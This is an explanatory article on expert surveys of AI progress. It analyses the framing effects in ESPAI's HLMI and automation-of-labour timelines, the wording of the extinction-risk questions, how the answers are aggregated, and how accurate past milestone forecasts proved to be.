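| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts seems to be shrinking in years, but not as a ratio. In 2022, the forecast for FAOL was a little under four times as far away as the one for HLMI. In 2024, the forecasts were 74 years for FAOL and 18 for HLMI, a ratio of slightly more than four.

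One might even expect full automation of labor (FAOL) to arrive before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), since "every task" arguably includes tasks that are not part of any job. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asked whether researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people and the world to then leave that ability unused for generations.

The result is a little less absurd than it sounds, because each respondent got only one of the two questions, chosen at random, so nobody gave both dates. Delays in adopting the technology would not explain the gap, since both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Something about the FAOL question still made a similar group of researchers answer very differently, and there are several possible explanations.

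Some respondents may have read FAOL as a question about adoption, because the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, and a researcher halfway through a 15-minute survey could make the same mistake. That reading would lead to later dates, since replacing people in every occupation would take much longer than building machines that could do so. People may also picture different work, for example physical jobs when they read "occupation" and work at a computer when they read "task". In either case, the group asked about occupations and the group asked about tasks would have been forecasting different events, so their dates need not conflict.

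Adamczewski's analysis of the FAOL answers fits this explanation. For 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster of respondents who gave probabilities near zero and another who gave probabilities near 100%. The HLMI answers did not split this way. Respondents reading the same question in two different ways would produce this pattern, but so would real disagreement about how hard the last few jobs will be to automate.

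The questions asked beforehand seem to me the most natural explanation for a gap in this direction. FAOL respondents had already thought about single occupations, including one that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and HLMI respondents had not. Someone who has just decided that machines will not be able to replace a judge or a nurse for 80 years can hardly say that all occupations will be automatable in 20. An HLMI respondent has to think of hard cases without help and may not think of any. This explanation would not show that 2116 is the better forecast, since people may put the last job too far in the future because it is the hardest one they can imagine.

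Only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents could allow for wars or economic collapse, which would make their dates later. Adamczewski's figures allow a rough check of how much this could matter. In the fixed-years framing, respondents on average gave HLMI an 18.3% chance within ten years and FAOL a 6.0% chance. If the two groups agreed about the technology and the clause explained the whole gap between these averages, FAOL respondents would have to put the chance of avoiding such a disruption at 6.0 / 18.3, or about a third. That would leave a two-thirds chance of a disruption severe enough to stop automation within ten years. Hardly anyone believes that, so the clause can account for only a small part of the gap.

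Grace and colleagues list the clause and the earlier questions as possible causes of the difference, but say they do not know what explains it. Portfolio reports that the team behind the 2024 survey was still unsure.

A third set of answers from 2023 gives a timeline closer to the one for HLMI than to the one for FAOL. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If a third of the distance took ten years, the rest would take another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But these projections are weak evidence for the earlier date, because each covers a single area, and many areas will probably reach human level before machines can do everything.

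Adamczewski prefers to treat HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking the same question and to combine the answers. Together with his other changes to the analysis, this gives a 50% date of 2073. He argues that publishing two headline dates lets people choose the one they like, and finds that the HLMI date has had far more coverage. Combining the answers makes sense if the gap is a framing effect, but if half the respondents were thinking of feasibility and the others of adoption, the combined date describes neither.

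### Four questions about catastrophe

ESPAI 2023 also covered the worst outcomes in four ways, with three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment and an "extremely bad" option in the question about long-run outcomes.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
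| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The medians exaggerate the difference between the loss-of-control version and the general one. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the respondents give 10% or more. The last column shows that 47% did so in the general version and 51% in the loss-of-control version. With samples of this size, a difference of four percentage points could well be chance.

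The order still looks wrong, because the loss-of-control version is narrower and should have had a lower share. In 2022, the medians were also 5% for the general version and 10% for loss of control, though they came from only 149 and 162 answers. Perhaps a catastrophe seems more likely when a named cause makes it easier to imagine. As one would expect, the hundred-year limit lowered the share, by six points.

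The format of the question about long-run outcomes seems to matter more. An extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as extinction or disempowerment, unless a respondent thinks that permanent disempowerment would not be so bad or that AI will cause it before HLMI exists. Yet the mean was 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for the general extinction-or-disempowerment question. This time the same people answered both, so many of them must have given inconsistent figures. One likely reason is that they had to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, four of which were not extremely bad, whereas they could answer the general question without lowering the probability of a good outcome. The general question also comes later, after respondents have read much more about what could go wrong.

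All four questions cover outcomes besides extinction, so none gives the probability of extinction alone. Three include disempowerment that is similarly permanent and severe. Many respondents would count it as disempowerment if AI systems permanently took control of the world but kept eight billion people alive and comfortable. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace explains that the team chose the broader wording because it was interested in anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. The fourth question is even vaguer, since it mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome and respondents have to decide what else qualifies.

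The survey does not show how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment. Someone who gave 5% to the general question may have put 4% on disempowerment and 1% on extinction, or the reverse. Grace thinks the share for literal extinction may be low, because some respondents wrote in other risks and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about other things. A headline that gives 5% as researchers' estimate of extinction risk therefore probably overstates what the median respondent meant.

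### Five percent or one in fifteen million

All these questions ask for a percentage. Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (2023) asked college graduates without special expertise for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller (results as given in Bouchard, 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*).

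The second group had both a different answer format and a list of examples, so comparing the two groups cannot show which change made the difference. Either way, it is worrying that the percentage version produced the same 5% as the general question in ESPAI. If the AI researchers' answers depended as much on how the question was asked, their 5% would not indicate even roughly how large they think the risk is.

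Grace doubts that they are. She first argues that someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This would be a good argument if people had a figure in mind and only had to round it. But the college graduates did answer 5%, and a similar group given odds answered 1 in 15 million, so many of them probably had no figure in mind and produced one to fit the question.

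Her argument from the other answers is better. Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of these were clumsy ways of writing tiny numbers, or if the large answers were sincere and those around 5% were not. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for much smaller fractions, but that would not change the median.

She also points out that people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had not. If a few examples of rare events could lower people's estimates for good, she would expect anyone who thinks seriously about the subject to come across such examples and give lower estimates. This is some evidence against a lasting effect, but researchers who find the risk alarming are more likely to keep reading about it, so the group that had thought a lot about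 it would have high estimates even if careful thought lowered them.

Grace notes that, to her knowledge, the effect has been seen only once, and that lower answers are not necessarily better. A person who has just read about lightning may be anchored to a probability that has nothing to do with AI. Grace and colleagues plausibly suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them, but the researchers still gave dates twice as far away when asked for probabilities instead of years.

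The direct test would be to give a random half of ESPAI's respondents the lightning example and ask them for odds. Grace does not report trying this. Until someone does, the case for trusting the size of the 5% figure rests on arguments about what researchers would probably do.

### A vote reported as a probability

Bouchard mainly criticized a question from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

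The institute had asked panellists what percentage of the LEAP panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, so their answers were not those probabilities. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, explained that this question lets the institute reward accurate answers. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes.

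A predicted share of the vote differs from a probability. Bouchard describes two panellists who both expect 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario. One is 51% sure and the other 99% sure, yet both should answer 30%. Bouchard also imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree, whether or not it has. Two people who put the chance of an eruption at 51% and 49% should therefore answer 100% and 0%, even though their beliefs are almost the same.

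The scenarios for AI are less clear-cut than an eruption, so panellists can expect a split vote. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. If it does not, she expects 15% to choose it anyway, because some people are easily impressed. The average share she should expect is

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%.

This is almost exactly the 23% the institute reported, but it comes from someone who thinks the chance of rapid progress is 10%. If she gives the most likely share instead of the average, she will answer 15%. A colleague who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel will be unanimous and correct, would also expect an average share of 23%, so readers cannot tell these people apart from the answers alone.

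Murphy at first defended presenting the shares as probabilities, but agreed that the report should say "best matching" because reality might not closely resemble any of the scenarios. The institute later went further, and Bouchard recorded on 2 December 2025 that it had changed both the report and its online announcement. Both now describe the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

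The correction was right, but it could change only the description of the results. If the people who wrote the report mistook a share of votes for a probability, some panellists probably did the same when they answered. In that case, the 23% combines answers to two questions in unknown proportions.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a song as good as one from a major record label. Household robots load and unload dishwashers in some homes, with occasional human help. Bouchard considered this close to artificial general intelligence, or possibly there already, and thought the lowest option should have described little or no progress. A panellist who expects AI to stagnate has to choose "slow". People also often treat survey options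 as a guide to what is reasonable, so a panellist who had expected modest progress may decide that this was too cautious.

Murphy replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this, and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. Murphy also said that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. That does little to defend the question, because two readers can choose the same scenario and mean very different things if one thinks it describes something close to general intelligence and the other thinks it describes last year's products. Finding out how far the original options influenced the answers would require a second version with a stagnation scenario at the bottom.

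### What testing can and cannot do

Interviews before a survey goes out, like AI Impacts' think-aloud tests, can catch misreadings of this sort. If a participant says that companies will take decades to adopt the technology, the interviewer can tell that they have missed the instruction about feasibility. A few such interviews might also have revealed that people were treating LEAP's question about votes as a question about probability.

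Interviews are much less useful for finding gaps like the one between fixed years and fixed probabilities. A respondent can understand the question perfectly and give sensible reasons for answering 34 years, without knowing that she would have said 17 if asked the other version. Only a comparison between random groups reveals this. Such comparisons sometimes show that the wording makes no difference. In 2023, half of those asked how much priority society should give AI safety research saw four examples of such research, and the other half saw a fifth as well, about bias in AI. The extra example did not affect the answers, but it was a small change compared with asking about occupations instead of tasks.

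Randomising the wording shows how much it changes the answers, but it reveals the cause only if the versions differ in one respect. The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several, which is why the gap remains unexplained after four surveys. AI Impacts could ask about FAOL with and without the questions on single occupations, and with and without the clause about disruption. Splitting the 774 people who got the FAOL question in 2023 into these four groups would leave fewer than 200 in each, which should be enough to detect an effect of decades but perhaps not one of a few years.

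Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show which wording produces the better forecast. When one half of the sample says 17 years and the other half says 34, AI Impacts combines the answers into an estimate of 24 years. That estimate is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on how many people saw each version and how the team averages their answers.

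## How are thousands of answers turned into one number?

To get its combined date of 2047 for HLMI, AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a curve that gives a probability for every future date, then averages the curves. It can't average the answers directly because half of the respondents named years and the other half gave probabilities, and one person's "20 years" can't sensibly be averaged with another's "30%".

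### From three answers to a curve

The team first cleaned the data. Some people typed a year, such as "2033", instead of a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. It removed incomplete answers, answers without a usable number, and answers in which the chance that an event had happened fell over time, which is impossible. This removed at most 1,356 of the 17,793 sets of answers about dates, or just under 8%. The team kept answers of "never" and replaced the word with 100,000,000 years.

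The next step is to fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability. Gamma distributions are a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Two numbers can be adjusted: *k* sets the curve's shape, and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. The chance that the event happens at around time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k* − 1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), and adding up these chances from today until *t* gives *F*(*t*), the probability that it has happened by then. If the respondent's years are *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ and the probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the software looks for the *k* and *θ* that minimise

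(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))².

A gamma curve fits many people's answers well. For example, the median answers for HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 matches these closely, reaching the same probabilities after 4.9, 20 and 53 years.

But a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot match every set of three points. Adamczewski found that when it can't, it tends to fit two closely and miss the third. In the worst cases he shows, the missed point is always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at more than 99.9%, multiplying the odds by 777. He attributes this to the squared differences, which count a gap of five percentage points the same at 50% and at 99%, although near 99% it is a far bigger change of opinion. He informally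 estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

### Averaging the curves

With *n* respondents, the aggregate forecast is

*A*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*,

and the published date is the year in which *A*(*t*) reaches 50%. One way to understand *A*(*t*) is to imagine picking a respondent at random and adopting their opinion. Before you know whom you will get, *A*(*t*) is your probability that the event happens by time *t*.

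An example made up for this article shows how this differs from averaging dates. Take two respondents whose curves are exponential, the simplest kind of gamma (*k* = 1). If *m* is the number of years until a person's probability reaches 50%, the curve is *F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). One respondent has *m* = 10 and the other *m* = 100. Their average reaches 50% when

2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/100) = 1,

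which happens at about 26 years. By then the first respondent is at 83.5% and the second at 16.5%. The mean of their two dates is 55 years, more than twice as long.

The averaged curve gives an earlier date because a probability cannot go below zero. If the second respondent changes her 50% date from 100 years to 1,000, the mean of the two dates jumps from 55 years to 505, but the averaged curve still reaches 50% at about 49 years. For the same reason, a few answers of "never" have little effect. If a tenth of the sample gives HLMI no chance, the average reaches 50% when the rest average about 56%. Grace and colleagues report that the size of the number they used for "never" made no difference to their analysis.

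The early part of the averaged curve depends mostly on the people who expect HLMI soon. In the example, the average reaches 10% after 2.9 years, when one respondent's curve is at 18% and the other's is at 2%. The real data are similar, with a mean chance of HLMI within ten years of 18.3%, well above the median of 10%.

Averaging also mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. Suppose one researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive in exactly 10 years and another is certain that it will take exactly 100. Their averaged curve stays at 50% for the 90 years in between, which looks like deep uncertainty even though both researchers are certain.

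### Why "the average researcher expects HLMI in 2047" is loose

Among respondents who gave a number of years until HLMI is 50% likely, Adamczewski found a mean of 1,310 years, which would put the date at 3333 rather than anywhere near 2047. A few enormous answers pull the mean far above the median of 20 years.

Grace and colleagues confusingly refer at one point to "the mean 50% prediction for HLMI", which sounds like an average of dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 a "median estimate". This is right in the sense that 2047 is the median of the averaged curve, but most readers will think it is the middle researcher's answer. It is more careful to say that the probabilities AI researchers give for HLMI by 2047 average 50%.

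### What the 2024 reanalysis changed

In December 2024, AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers. He rewrote the code from scratch because the old analysis relied on notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. According to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, anyone can now use the new code for their own analysis.

He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three of a person's points. The results hardly changed, even though some of the original fits were bad. They also changed little when he kept the gamma distribution but penalized errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he does not fully understand it.

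He also took the median of the curves instead of the mean, so that the aggregate for each year is the middle respondent's probability. Adding a third person to the made-up example, with a 50% date of 30 years, shows the effect:

| Three respondents with 50% dates of 10, 30 and 100 years | 10% likely after | 50% likely after | 90% likely after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the curves | 3.3 years | 28 years | 181 years |
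| Median of the curves | 4.6 years | 30 years | 100 years |

The median curve is that of the person in the middle. It starts later than the mean curve and finishes much earlier, because it isn't affected by how far away the other two are. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey.

His third change was to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers. Since more than twice as many people had answered the HLMI question, he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two equal weight. These are his results next to those of the original method, as he recalculated them:

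| ESPAI 2023 | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 (2116 in the paper) | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date is 26 years later than the well-known date for HLMI and about 40 years earlier than the date for FAOL. Nearly all of the difference comes from pooling the two questions. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps them separate, his method and the original method give very similar 50% years.

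His 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the original date for either question. Pooling alone could not cause this, because the average of two curves always lies between them, so the switch from mean to median must be responsible. He trusts this change least, rating his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low", compared with "moderate" for pooling and "high" for the flexible curves.

A post on the forum LessWrong announced the reanalysis under the title *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*. The title is fair for readers who had been told 2047, but the reanalysis gives a date earlier than 2116, which others had been told. Adamczewski arrived at his date by giving more weight to a question that had always produced later dates. He did not find that researchers expect HLMI later than the original paper reported.

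There is no agreed rule for choosing between the mean and the median. A common objection to the mean is that it barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean is still 5.05%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski could not use it because many respondents' probabilities are exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the whole result zero.

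He found that the ordinary mean roughly equals the geometric mean after raising every answer below 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90%. He considers this too drastic, since half the survey's respondents have to say when a milestone will be 10% and 90% likely. But ignoring the extremes makes sense if people who write 0% are overconfident or only rounding, and we can't tell from the survey how many of them are.

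### A narrow band around a wide disagreement

Grace and colleagues draw a 95% confidence interval around the averaged curve, and for HLMI in 2023 it is narrow. They calculate it with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing respondents and recording how much the average changes. The interval therefore shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, but it doesn't measure how many people hold an opinion close to that average.

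Suppose that the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 disagreed as much as possible, with half saying that it is certain by some date and half saying that it is impossible. The mean would be 50% and the standard deviation 50 percentage points. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, or 50 / √1,714 = 1.2 points, so the 95% interval would run from about 47.6% to 52.4%, even though every respondent answered either 0% or 100%. With the 461 people who answered in 2022, the same disagreement would give an interval almost twice as wide. Grace and colleagues warn in the caption to their chart that the interval was thinner in 2023 because the sample was larger, and that this did not mean researchers' forecasts had converged.

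Adamczewski shades the area that contains the middle half of individual curves to show how much respondents disagree. For the pooled question, the middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. By 2103, the range was from 25% to 100%. He also tried shading the middle 95%, but it covered almost the whole chart. He is very confident that showing this range is an improvement, and he is surely right, although some of the spread comes from differences in how the question was worded.

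The bars in the paper's chart of milestones show another kind of range, from the year the averaged curve reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. These bars are often long, and a larger sample would not shorten them, because they show the uncertainty in the combined forecast and not the error in measuring it.

### One number for the risk

Each respondent answers the questions about catastrophe with a single percentage, so no curves are needed, but the choice of summary statistic matters even more. On the general extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. No answer in the lower half exceeded 5%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27.4%.

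The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is the estimate you would get, on average, by picking a researcher at random, so it makes more sense for someone who must act on the group's opinion without knowing which members are right. However, the mean is easier to distort. If one respondent in twenty carelessly typed 100%, this could raise the mean by up to five percentage points and might leave the median unchanged.

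Because so many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, the median can also hide a change of opinion or exaggerate one. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Portfolio reports that in the following survey, in 2024, the median for the general extinction-or-disempowerment question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

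A third option is to report how many people gave at least a certain probability. Across all three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more and 26% gave 25% or more, according to Portfolio. A headline writer could therefore cite "half of AI researchers" or "a quarter of AI researchers", depending on the threshold. Such shares are easy to understand, and a few extreme answers cannot change them much, but a 10% threshold counts someone who answers 10% the same as someone who answers 90%.

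Because so many answers are round numbers, the difference between "at least" and "more than" matters. In one passage, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or disempowerment, but in their abstract and the chart of the same results, they give the threshold as at least 10%. Only the second description includes respondents who typed exactly 10, one of the most natural answers.

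## Have the forecasts come true?

Some of the dates forecast in these surveys have now passed. Since 2016, ESPAI has asked about 32 fairly narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and others have since checked which of them machines can do. The 2016 forecasts held up reasonably well, but the 2022 forecasts for the same tasks looked poor within a year.

### How to score a forecast

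A forecast can be scored only if it gives a probability, a date and a milestone that outsiders can recognise. For example, "a 50% chance that by 2023 AI can write a history essay that would get high grades" can be scored if people agree on what counts as high grades.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. If a forecaster gave an event probability *p*, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who said 90% gets 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it did not. Her final score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

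A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events she calls 30% likely happen, about 70% of those she calls 70% likely happen, and so on. But she can be calibrated without being useful. If a third of all tasks get done and she gives every task a 33% chance, she is calibrated but can't tell anyone which tasks will be done first.

In 2016 the median respondent gave machines an even chance of beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but machines had not done so by then. That one miss proves little, and even seven such forecasts are a weak test. If seven independent events each have a 50% chance of happening, there is a 45% chance that at most two or at least five of them will happen, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will often look biased.

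AI milestones are not independent, which makes the test weaker still. One new system can complete several at once, as ChatGPT did in 2022. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* tasks are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 32 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, that is 4.4. Nobody has measured the correlation for ESPAI's tasks, so 0.2 is only an illustration, but a list of 32 clearly contains far fewer than 32 separate tests.

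### Predictions made before ESPAI

Most older predictions of human-level AI didn't include probabilities, so they are hard to score in this way. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found 95 timelines for human-level AI in a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. More than a third of the 95 put it about 15 to 25 years ahead, although they were made in different decades. All the predictions whose date had passed by 2012 were wrong.

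Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' timelines were much like everyone else's. Critics have often cited this finding as a reason not to ask experts, but in 2016 Katja Grace reported that it was based on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The collection is also an imperfect guide to surveys because people who announce a date in public have chosen to do so, and may well be more confident or more excited than researchers who answer a questionnaire.

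### The 2016 milestones

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (February 2023), Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities checked which of the 32 tasks machines had done about six and a half years after the survey. A feasible task could still take a laboratory up to a year, so he used the median respondent's probabilities that each task would be feasible within five and a half years. Those probabilities implied that machines would have done about nine tasks, and he judged that they had done ten.

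His table also makes it possible to check calibration:

| Chance of being feasible within 5.5 years (median respondent, 2016) | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The forecasts had an overall Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Levermore then multiplied all the forecast timelines by 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.26, and divided them by 1.5, which worsened it to 0.29. This suggests that the respondents had the general pace of progress about right.

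The researchers were less good at telling the tasks apart. Their unrounded score was 0.213, only slightly better than the 0.216 they would have got by giving all 32 tasks a 28% chance, their own average. Part of the reason is that Levermore rounded each probability down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which he admits is unfair to the respondents. Shuffling the forecasts at random among the tasks raises the score to 0.27 on average across all possible shuffles, which suggests that the researchers did know something about the order. Levermore reported 0.31, but he shuffled only once and happened to get a higher score than average.

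The score also depends on who decides whether a task is done. The history essay had to "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". One teacher judged two essays by ChatGPT to be below average. Another gave one about whaling and the industrial revolution 5 out of 9, which is a strong pass but not a high grade. Levermore counted the task as not done, though he thought GPT-4, released a few weeks later, would probably pass.

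Two debatable verdicts out of 32 are enough to turn his result from fairly good to mediocre. He first calculated a score of 0.19 and found that counting the essay task as done would raise it to 0.21. He then decided that another task, explaining a machine's moves in a computer game, had been done, and that change alone raised the score to 0.21. With both tasks counted as done, the score would be 0.24, close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%.

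A little later, Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) compared the year each task became 50% likely in the same forecasts with the year a machine first did it. His verdicts in this comparison match Levermore's except on the essay, which he counts as done in 2023. The two did not work independently, since Levermore thanks Alexander for comments on a draft.

| Result by 2023, according to Alexander | Tasks (year with even odds in the 2016 survey) |
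|---|---|
| Earlier than forecast | Making a video of a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining moves in a game (all 2026) |
| In the year forecast | Poker (2019), history essay (2023) |
| Up to a year late | Grouping unfamiliar objects (2020.5), sorting long lists (2021), answering factoid questions (2021) |
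| Date passed, not done | StarCraft (2020), Angry Birds (2020), Atari games after 20 minutes' practice (2021), folding laundry (2021.5), phone banking (2022) |

Alexander says that the respondents were too early on six tasks and too late on six, and calls their accuracy "mind-boggling". His dates make them too early on seven or eight, depending on whether an error of half a year counts. A larger inconsistency is that his first list, which the table above follows, has machines making the new video in 2021 and transcribing speech as well as people in 2022, while his later lists say neither has happened yet. If neither has, the 2016 respondents were too late on four tasks and too early on at least seven, and they no longer look unbiased.

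AI could do language and coding tasks sooner than researchers predicted, but games and robotics took longer. Some of the game forecasts may have missed only because nobody tried, since a lab that can sell a chatbot has little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. The missed forecast for folding laundry is better evidence that researchers were too optimistic, because a robot that could fold as well and as fast as a shop employee would be worth a lot of money.

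### The same tasks in 2022

ESPAI asked a mostly new group of researchers about the same 32 tasks in the summer of 2022. When Alexander checked their answers in 2023, AI had done nine of the tasks earlier than the median respondent expected and none later. It had done eight of those nine before the date by which respondents gave it even a 10% chance of doing so.

The count of nine early tasks and no late ones is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because no task could have been late by 2023. The earliest date given even odds in the 2022 answers was 2024, for Angry Birds. Anyone who scores forecasts before their dates have passed will find only the events that came early.

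Machines had also done three of the nine before the survey began. The program Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, and three judges agreed that Pluribus played "well enough to win the World Series of Poker". The 2022 respondents still expected machines to reach that standard in 2027. They may not have heard of Pluribus, since most AI researchers don't work on poker, or they may have thought that beating professionals is not the same as winning a huge tournament. Some probably assumed that a survey would not ask about something that had already happened.

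That excuse does not apply to the tasks that ChatGPT completed. It came out less than four months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five open milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. If respondents had been well calibrated, about three of the 29 tasks that remain after leaving out the three finished ones would eventually be completed before their 10% dates. At least five were completed that early within a year. This is a bad result, but one system accounted for all five, so it is better described as one large surprise than as five separate mistakes.

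Researchers did worse in 2022 than in 2016, even though they had six more years of progress to learn from. Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was lucky. He cites Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of human-level AI always put it about 30 years away, and suggests that people choose an interval that sounds reasonable for a hard problem without working out a date. A researcher who always says "six years" would be wrong by one year if asked in 2016 about something that happens in 2023, and by five years if asked in 2022.

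Alexander tests this by checking how far the dates moved between the two surveys. They would stay the same if respondents had a fixed date in mind, and move by six years if respondents had a fixed interval in mind. The median change was three years. This fits his suspicion and the clustering that Armstrong and Sotala found, but it would also fit a group that thought progress on these tasks had been slower than expected since 2016. The order of the tasks is a better reason for doubt. Alexander estimates a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected machines to do the tasks and the order in which machines did them.

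### Novels before theorems

Most of the 2023 forecasts can't be scored yet. Grace and colleagues report that 33 of the 39 tasks had at least even odds of being feasible within ten years, so many of the forecast dates are in the late 2020s and early 2030s. For now, the tasks that respondents thought hardest are more interesting, because if one became feasible soon, its forecast would be off by many years. The table's date for the novel comes from AI Impacts, and the other dates are 2023 plus the waits that Grace and colleagues give in their preprint.

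| Task | Even odds by |
|---|---|
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | About 2030 |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference | 2035 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 2035 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write a paper on it | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 |
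| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 |

Respondents thus expected AI to write a best-seller about 15 years before it proved publishable theorems and 20 years before it solved a famous open problem. This was a sensible guess at the time. Grace and colleagues point out that a review of AI benchmarks published in April 2024 still found that machines were worse than people at competition mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

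Progress has been very fast since then. FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. But that score does not complete either task in the survey, because the people who set FrontierMath problems already know the answers.

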